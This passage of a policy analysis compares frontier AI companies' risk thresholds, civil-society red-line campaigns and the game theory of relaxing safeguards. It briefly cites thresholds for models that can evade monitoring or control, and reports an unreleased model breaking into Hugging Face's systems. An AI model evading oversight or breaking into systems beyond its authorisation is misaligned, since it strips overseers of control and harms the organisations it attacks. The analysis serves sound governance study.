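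Companies also have a financial interest in the answer. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug manufacturers can't be the sole judges of their products' safety. They were alarmed that Google had set its own threshold for cyberattacks, would decide whether a model had reached it, and would choose the response. Google had just reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for that threshold. Many experts seem to share the concern. In a 2024 survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

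This is a strong argument for a public decision but a weaker one for giving any particular non-profit a say, because nobody elected the think tanks or university centres either.

The Frontier Model Forum gave the industry's position in its February 2025 brief on thresholds. It accepted that risk thresholds require difficult trade-offs between values, and said they should be set after a "multilateral discussion". But it didn't think anyone could yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because there is so little historical data. For now, the Forum prefers capability thresholds because they are easier to measure.

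The Forum is right about the measurements, as the blanks in the Berkeley paper show, but this doesn't explain why each company should choose its own capability thresholds. Raman and colleagues point out that a capability threshold also contains a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, though less explicitly. The Forum didn't say how good the estimates would have to become, so the public discussion could be delayed indefinitely. It's also unclear whom the Forum would invite. It wanted people "from across the AI lifecycle", and its examples elsewhere in the brief are developers, deployers and regulators.

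The brief also describes a newer approach, which Meta uses. The developer names outcomes it must prevent, works out how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of those scenarios. The word "uniquely" could allow the risk creep described earlier, because a dangerous model might pass if a rival's model could already enable the same scenario. Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight models.

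Some outsiders saw no need to wait for better estimates. At the Paris session, participants pointed out that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss its thresholds. Özcan adds that in radiology and food safety, experts set interim limits by consensus where data are scarce. CFG and IDAIS would both start with capabilities, as the Forum prefers, so the practical dispute is mostly about who sets the capability thresholds and who checks them.

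### What civil society gains and risks

By working with companies, outside groups can learn about unpublished test results and records of misuse, which they need in order to propose realistic thresholds. Their advice can also have a large effect if a leading developer takes it, as Anthropic did when ARC Evals helped to design one of its first triggers.

Company staff took part in most of these proposals, usually as individuals. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website lists the chief executives of the Chinese companies Zhipu and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance among the signatories in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and Google DeepMind's Ian Goodfellow signed the Global Call. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed it as a company, but none of the Frontier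 Model Forum's six founding and early members did. The individual signatures suggest that some senior staff want shared limits, but they don't commit their employers.

The Berkeley paper provides a little evidence against the common worry that companies will weaken whatever they help to write. Raman and colleagues consulted people from industry, government, academia and civil society at two meetings in late 2024. Their first draft covered only dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After the second meeting, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic loss, which the companies' frameworks mostly leave out. However, outsiders can't tell who argued for what.

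Funding is another threat to independence. Newman and colleagues say cross-industry initiatives aren't necessarily independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs, and the Berkeley team had a grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre. But a non-profit that relies on a few donors has a reason to study the risks they care about. The Venice scientists wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund verification research, so that it would stay independent.

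Some people also work with both non-profits and developers. Dan Hendrycks advises the developer xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that signed the Global Call. Such ties may give a non-profit useful knowledge, but they make it harder for the public to tell whether its advice is independent.

A group can also lend credibility to a weak policy by taking part. Under the last of the Seoul clauses, a company can report that it consulted civil society without showing that it took any of the advice. ARC Evals had a similar problem in 2023, when readers took its support for company policies as a case against regulation. The same could happen to the Global Call's organisers, who cite the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies have started to put red lines into practice, but add that the definitions need to be stronger and more consistent.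 A company could quote the first point and leave out the second.

Watchdogs that score the companies' frameworks avoid most of these risks, but they see only what the companies choose to publish. Civil society groups faced a similar choice over whether to help draft the European code of practice.

### Where the groups disagree

Civil society groups disagree about which harms deserve a threshold. IDAIS and CFG concentrate on catastrophes. Raman and colleagues think a narrow focus on advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities distracts from harm AI already causes, and lets companies avoid responsibility for slower damage to society. Some participants in Paris also warned against groupthink about the usual three areas of weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

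The case for starting with catastrophes is that they can't be undone. They also suit thresholds better than gradual harms do, because a developer can test one model for its ability to help with a biological weapon and hold it back if the result is bad. Discrimination or unemployment may build up over years as many organisations use many models, without any single release crossing a threshold. Raman and colleagues recognise this difference and suggest restricting certain uses or requiring safeguards for gradual harms. They would reserve a complete halt for dangers that developers can measure more directly.

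Groups also disagree about whether shared thresholds are enough. The Global Call's signatories include PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both could sign because the text doesn't specify any red lines or what would happen to existing models. Some signatories would probably object once governments chose specific lines.

The burden of proof could be the most divisive part. Supporters of the Global Call, writing on the OECD's website, would require developers to prove that a system will stay within the red lines even when users try to trick it. They think developers of today's large language models "probably" can't do this, in which case the developers would have to redesign their systems. If governments applied that standard strictly, it would effectively halt many current models. Özcan, by contrast, says thresholds needn't undermine innovation.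 A group could therefore support shared thresholds and still oppose a pause, but only if it accepted a weaker standard of proof.

### The 2026 deadline

None of these proposals became a common standard. The Paris session left open how to measure thresholds, how to build consensus on them and how to respond when a model crosses one. IDAIS called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" in Shanghai in July 2025. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists at the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London focused on two urgent dangers, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and asked states to work together to prevent them.

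The Global Call's organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and define clear, verifiable ones at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They also hoped that by December either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

At the Geneva meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026). The next meeting in the series is due in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*), five months after the campaign's deadline. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

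Later that month, 22 countries adopted a declaration in favour of common standards, mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek news report, the organisers deliberately didn't ask for a pause or slowdown. The United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development, didn't sign, and neither did Britain or France.

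Countries were discussing autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples, in a separate diplomatic process, and Guterres wanted treaty negotiations on them to begin in 2026. On 21 November, countries agreed only to work on a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Guterres urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

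## How far the companies' published thresholds differ, 2025 to 2026

The companies kept revising their own limits while outsiders were proposing limits for the whole industry. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's entry for AI research comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU.

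| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher level: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | High: meaningfully helps novices to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
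| Cyberattacks | None | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them. Critical: attacks many well-protected systems in new ways without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Tier 2 (May 2026): matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can evade monitoring. Tier 3: beats the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress. Higher level: can replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

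OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three and may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after it found that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by December.

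In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described requirements it had added since publishing its framework, including safety cases and stronger evidence that a model behaves well during training. It said these had slowed its releases. OpenAI may therefore be stricter in practice than its published framework, but outsiders can only use that older text to compare thresholds.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's policy was still the latest at the end of July 2026, according to the list of versions on the company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

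### Biological weapons: similar wording, different meanings

The companies come closest to agreement on biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reported an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift", where uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use. All six of the Forum's members at the time had a version of this threshold.

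OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds assume users with different levels of skill. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in a relevant field. Microsoft distinguishes medium-skilled people, such as those with a science education, from low-skilled people. It rates a model "High" if it meaningfully helps medium-skilled people with a known weapon, and "Critical" if it makes the task significantly easier for low-skilled people. OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model that helps an expert develop a new threat, or that needs no human involvement. A "Critical" rating could therefore refer to quite different dangers at the two companies.

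The companies also leave the amount of help vague, describing it as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum accepts that each developer has to use its own judgement, but warns that this could make safety standards harder to compare across companies. It suggests that they agree on what "significant" means.

The companies also define the baseline, the situation without the model, differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI, and Amazon with the research and tools that are publicly available now.

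In an invented example, novices complete 10% of a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% with today's best public models, and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools and five compared with today's public models. Two companies that ran the same study but chose different baselines could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the increase is significant.

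Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rewritten their biological thresholds since the Forum's survey. Anthropic's threshold also used to cover radiological and nuclear weapons, but version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological ones. That version also has a higher threshold for new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps only a few hundred people in the world.

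Google DeepMind's earlier threshold concerned help with scientific protocols that substantially increased an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Its current threshold concerns expected harm, and the company has added a lower level for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

These changes have made the thresholds harder to compare. For example, a model that could teach a chemistry student to make a known poison and kill a few people might cross OpenAI's "High" threshold, which doesn't specify a minimum number of deaths. But it might not, because when OpenAI introduced the current levels, it described "High" capability in general as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The model probably wouldn't cross Anthropic's threshold or Google DeepMind's main one, though it might reach Google DeepMind's new lower level.

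### Automated AI research: no company is always stricter

All three companies worry about AI systems that speed up AI research, because every other danger could then arrive sooner. Anthropic gives the most exact test. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial part of the cause.

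Anthropic explains "twice as fast" with an example. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, their effective computing power grows ninefold. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, so effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but the company doesn't define "substantially". If automation made progress 60% faster, Google DeepMind might decide that a model had crossed its threshold, while the same model would still be some way short of Anthropic's.

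A model could also cross Anthropic's threshold before Google DeepMind's. Suppose it could do the work of every researcher at either company, but at four times the cost of employing them. It would cross Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times the cost. It would probably fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold for full automation, which requires "approximately comparable" costs.

OpenAI's tiers combine research skill with stealth. At Tier 2, a model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection. It's unclear where OpenAI would place a model that excelled at research but was bad at avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues still think agreement is easiest in this area, because a common limit on the speed of AI progress could cover all three companies' wording.

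### Cyberattacks: two kinds of threshold, and none

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, which OpenAI says Astra can do. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

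Google DeepMind's threshold is about the result. A model crosses it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold. Before dropping the category in February 2026, Anthropic had recognised in its policy that models able to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks. Anterola and colleagues quote the passage.

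Anterola and colleagues say a model can reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Invented numbers show how. Suppose a model can break into the software that small businesses use, with nobody guiding it. Criminals attempt 10,000 such attacks a year, the model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, and each success costs $100,000. The model then adds

10,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) × $100,000 = $30 million of harm a year.

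OpenAI would probably rate this model "High" as soon as testers saw it automate the attacks. The model would be far below Google DeepMind's threshold if the company took "severe" to mean $1 billion of harm a year. But if the same skills worked on hospital systems, and each successful attack cost $5 million, the model would add $1.5 billion of harm a year. It would then cross both thresholds, although its abilities hadn't changed.

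A model could also cross only Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose it gives expert attackers modest help in attacking power grids with known methods. They make 20 attempts a year, their success rate rises from 5% to 10%, and each success does $2 billion of damage. The model adds $2 billion of expected damage a year, well over the same limit. But it automates nothing and finds no new flaws, so OpenAI might leave it in the lowest tier of its governance framework, since that tier includes "material technical assistance" with known methods of attack.

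Companies can set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, or risk thresholds, which are closer to the harm itself. The two probably differ less in practice than in theory. For example, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by starting with a severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it, and then tests for those abilities.

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could realistically agree on a minimum at that level. They see no prospect yet of a similar agreement on OpenAI's "Critical" level, because neither of the other companies has anything like it.

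### What counts as severe, and when a model has crossed

The companies' frameworks use words such as "severe" for very different levels of harm. OpenAI's governance framework uses much the same figures as the California and New York laws: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Frontier Model Forum describes the economic harm that its members' frameworks prioritise as "tens of billions of dollars". Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

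An attack that cost $5 billion would meet only the first description. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy the law, while Anthropic deals with legal definitions in separate documents. But Anthropic's thresholds in the table come from its voluntary policy, which describes by far the most extreme catastrophe.

The companies also decide in different ways whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats its test results as the minimum a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It sometimes acts as if a model has crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. It confirmed them more than three weeks later.

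Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" to warn it before a model reaches the actual threshold. An alert leads the company to investigate more closely, and it may change the alert threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the actual one and that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will be decisive, and asks for a strong overall argument that the model is safe. So even if two companies worded their thresholds identically and got the same test results, one might act weeks before the other.

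According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta rates a model "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" by the catastrophes it could enable in its planned form of release. The same model could therefore receive a higher rating if released as open weights than if offered through a controlled interface. OpenAI's capability levels, by contrast, stay the same whoever has access, and the company considers access when it chooses safeguards.

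### How outsiders have counted and graded the frameworks

METR's December 2025 survey counted other components besides capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues summarise the results for the twelve policies:

- Nine set conditions for halting deployment.
- Eight set conditions for halting development.
- Nine said how often the company would evaluate its models.
- All twelve had some way of holding the company to account.

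The counts show only whether a policy has each component, so OpenAI's detailed cyber thresholds and a single vague sentence would each count once. The survey is also out of date on Anthropic, because METR used the company's May 2025 policy. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, so the survey can't show whether developers such as Zhipu set similar thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* goes further and scores the frameworks' content. Assessors from the non-profit SaferAI compared twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a quotation, a score and their reasoning for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the basis for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

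No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the usual categories.

A company that copied the best practice of its peers would score 75% for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), compared with a median of 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, it would score only 39%, compared with a median of 17%, so no company has a very good method for setting thresholds that the others could copy. The assessors suggest that risk analysis may depend on techniques that people are still developing.

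The assessors acknowledge several limits. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what those companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and the scoring required subjective judgement. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos was one of the assessors. A company that disagreed with SaferAI's idea of risk management would lose marks for it.

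An overall score is also a poor guide to any particular threshold. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided but still came first, partly because it did well on governance. It was the only company to describe in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. The edition that the SaferAI assessors discuss has 33 indicators in six areas and covers many practices outside the frameworks. It is therefore useful for judging a company as a whole, but a good grade could come from work unrelated to thresholds.

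### Is it too early for a common standard?

The companies have a reasonable case for waiting to adopt common thresholds. Google DeepMind describes its framework as based on "early and evolving research" and expects it to change substantially. The Frontier Model Forum says it's still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed even the widely accepted biological threshold. If every company had adopted Google DeepMind's wording of early 2025, Google DeepMind might have needed its rivals' permission to base its thresholds on expected harm or to add a lower warning level. The consensus on non-expert uplift also emerged without anyone imposing it, which suggests that companies can converge by watching one another.

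Anterola and colleagues reply that outsiders often can't compare or audit the thresholds, so a company can release a model quickly while claiming that its safety commitments match its rivals'. They are right about comparison, but an auditor doesn't need a common standard to check one company. A competent outsider with enough access could test whether a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" level without knowing Google DeepMind's framework. Vague words are a bigger obstacle, and a common threshold that used "significantly" would be no easier to audit than the present ones.

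A common standard matters more if the companies' different thresholds are treated as an experiment, because the results have to be comparable. When one company measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021 and another against the latest public models, nobody can tell which company's threshold gave the earlier warning.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes and explains its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or merely lowered its standards. Anthropic promises to record the changes in each new version, so outsiders can easily see that the cyber category is gone, but they still have no cyber threshold to check.

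Anthropic accepts part of this, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". It thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should try to harmonise the standards of evidence.

On balance, the immaturity of the science is a good reason to keep the tests and safeguards flexible, because both may need replacing within months. It's a weaker reason for each company to choose its own baseline year, its own idea of a novice or its own meaning of "severe". Companies could agree on these definitions now and still experiment with everything else. They could also keep their own thresholds but report results against the shared definitions, which would show how far apart the thresholds are.

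Meta and Microsoft would probably resist a fixed baseline the most. Both compare a new model with what is already available, including other companies' models. A model that adds little to today's risk could look much more dangerous when compared with the tools of 2021 or 2023, and the company would have to explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

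## Competition and the promise to pause, April 2025 to February 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, largely because it couldn't count on its competitors to do the same. Both companies said they wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

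### OpenAI's adjustment clause

A short section on marginal risk in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of capability if a rival develops or releases a model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a model could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and that its own safeguards would then reduce the risk by less.

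Under the conditions OpenAI attached, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Critics focused on a sentence in the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" after such a release. The next sentence set fairly strict conditions, but one of them, keeping stronger safeguards than the rival, is easy to meet if the rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 60%. The condition on overall risk would have to rule out such weak safeguards, and OpenAI itself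 judges whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what a rival has done. Companies keep some details of their safeguards private, so a rival that has published little may still have strong safeguards. A model that a rival has developed but not released would be even harder to assess.

Rivals' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Before any release that the framework covers, an internal group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards are good enough, partly by considering the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI compares a model's biological abilities with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't stop the model from being rated "High", but it can affect how much protection OpenAI thinks the model needs. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, with some redactions, but it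 has to announce a lower standard only when it formally adjusts its requirements.

Google DeepMind made a related point in its 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote. The framework would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For example, if Google DeepMind guards its model weights well but a rival leaves an equally capable model exposed, thieves can take the rival's model, and the public is hardly any safer. A company could treat this as a reason to seek common rules, or to spend less on security until others catch up.

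### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the exception at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

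Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic described the problem as one of collective action, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

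Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected models to cross thresholds clearly enough that it could persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

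Governments had moved slowly too, and Anthropic thought they had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, it doubted that one company could build the safeguards that later levels would need. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

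Anthropic said that defining its higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply would betray the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, it recommended that any developer whose model could dramatically speed up AI research should make a strong case that even people backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised security research, detailed records of its AI development, better tests and published reports, but it didn't promise to achieve the level of safety it recommended.

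Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also kept a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could do, or greatly accelerate, the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
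- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A pause would set Anthropic back least in these situations, because either it would be well ahead or its rivals would be careful. Anthropic made no promise for the situation it was worried about, a close race with at least one careless competitor. When it clarified the policy in April 2026, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do even without a policy.

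### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. His evidence includes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic changed the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change.

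Even some who accused Anthropic of breaking a promise didn't want it to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. He also thought Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause, though not because the old policy required it. In a separate exchange, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged how much policy and coordination to expect and was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most effect. Habryka responded that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

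thezvi also pointed out a practical difference. Under version 2, Anthropic could relax only if another developer had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could cross first. He worried that the existence of a worse competitor would become an excuse for almost any release.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also thought the old policy was flawed because it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, which could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

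Williams and Freund still had several objections. A pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, while a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then defends the release would attract much less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. And if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Williams and Freund also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

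Anthropic's critics sometimes overstate how firm the pledge was, since version 2 included an exception. But Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if others didn't keep up. For future models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them mainly if others do so or if it has a clear lead. This promise depends on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information.

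### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Counting only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, has a sensible rationale. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and may push ordinary users towards a less careful company.

The difficulty is the "risk creep" described earlier, and the effect of one company copying another's lower standards can be larger than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seek help with a serious attack and that each tries both leading models. Each company's safeguards stop 99% of them, and getting past one set of safeguards makes nobody more likely to get past the other. About 20 people get help:

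1,000 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 20.

Company B then releases a model whose safeguards stop only 90%, and the number of people who get help rises to 109. Company A responds by lowering its own safeguards to 92%. It is still more protective than B, but 172 people now get help, 63 more than before A's change.

Company A might reply that those people could have used B's model anyway. This would be true if everyone who could defeat A's safeguards could also defeat B's. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, A's change could add anywhere from 0 to 63 successful attackers. A would need information about B's users to find out how many.

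Whichever company releases a model next will start from a baseline of 172. If each company reports only what its latest change adds, none has to report the rise from 20 to 172. This is a reason to set limits on total risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe established risk management as deciding what risk is acceptable, then reducing the risk until it meets that standard. A baseline that rises with every release instead loosens the standard to fit the risk.

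Anthropic took a partial precaution in version 3.0. It promised to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created. If it cites rivals' models to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that justification plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve.

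In 2023, Anthropic refused to lower its own model's level because a rival's model was equally dangerous. By 2026 it accepted a similar argument, but only with these disclosures. The disclosures would make a rise in total risk easier to notice if Anthropic estimates the total honestly and can learn enough about its competitors, though Anthropic would still have a reason to describe its own contribution as small.

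### Why relaxing can pay: an illustration

A simple game between two companies shows why companies might weaken their safeguards even if they would all prefer strong ones. Each company chooses whether to keep or weaken its safeguards without knowing what the other will do. The scores are invented and stand for everything the two companies care about, including profit and reputation, but leave out harm to everyone else.

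| | Company B keeps its safeguards | Company B relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps its safeguards** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
| **Company A relaxes them** | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by relaxing its safeguards whether B keeps its own (8 instead of 6) or relaxes them (4 instead of 3). B faces the same choice, so both relax and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both kept their safeguards.

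Now suppose the companies agree to a common floor, with a penalty of 3 for falling below it. If an inspector catches every breach, a company that relaxes alone gets 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by complying. If both relax, each gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying while the other relaxed. Each company therefore does better by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other does.

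Inspectors will miss some breaches. If they catch a breach with probability *p*, the average penalty is 3*p*. A company that expects its rival to comply will also comply only if

8 − 3*p* < 6, or *p* > 2/3.

So the penalty works reliably only if inspectors catch more than two thirds of breaches. If they catch between one third and two thirds, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one is likely to relax while the other complies. Below one third, each company again does better by relaxing, whatever its rival does. A larger penalty would reduce the need for inspection. If it were 6, inspectors would need to catch only slightly more than one third of breaches.

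Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which may help. Suppose that once either company relaxes, both relax in every later round. A company that relaxes first gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in each later round. Even without a penalty, it would do better to comply if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But this works only if its rival notices the breach, and a company that thinks the next model will decide the whole race may not care much about later rounds.

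The scores could also be wrong. If relaxing safeguards alone brought a company only 5 points, because customers would leave or a disaster would ruin it, each company would keep its safeguards as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A reliable way to check on each other would then matter more than a penalty. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes most sense in this version of the game. OpenAI's clause covers the case where a rival has already relaxed its safeguards.

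Some evidence supports the more hopeful version. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, although nobody could punish them for refusing. But a company gives up far less by writing a framework than by delaying a model.

### What the companies stand to gain or lose

A company with expensive safeguards has the most to gain from protection against being undercut by rivals. A common minimum standard would make it easier to check a rival's claim to be just as careful, which Anterola and colleagues say outsiders often can't do now. It would also give Anthropic some of the information it needs to keep its conditional promises, and give OpenAI better evidence for deciding whether to use its adjustment clause.

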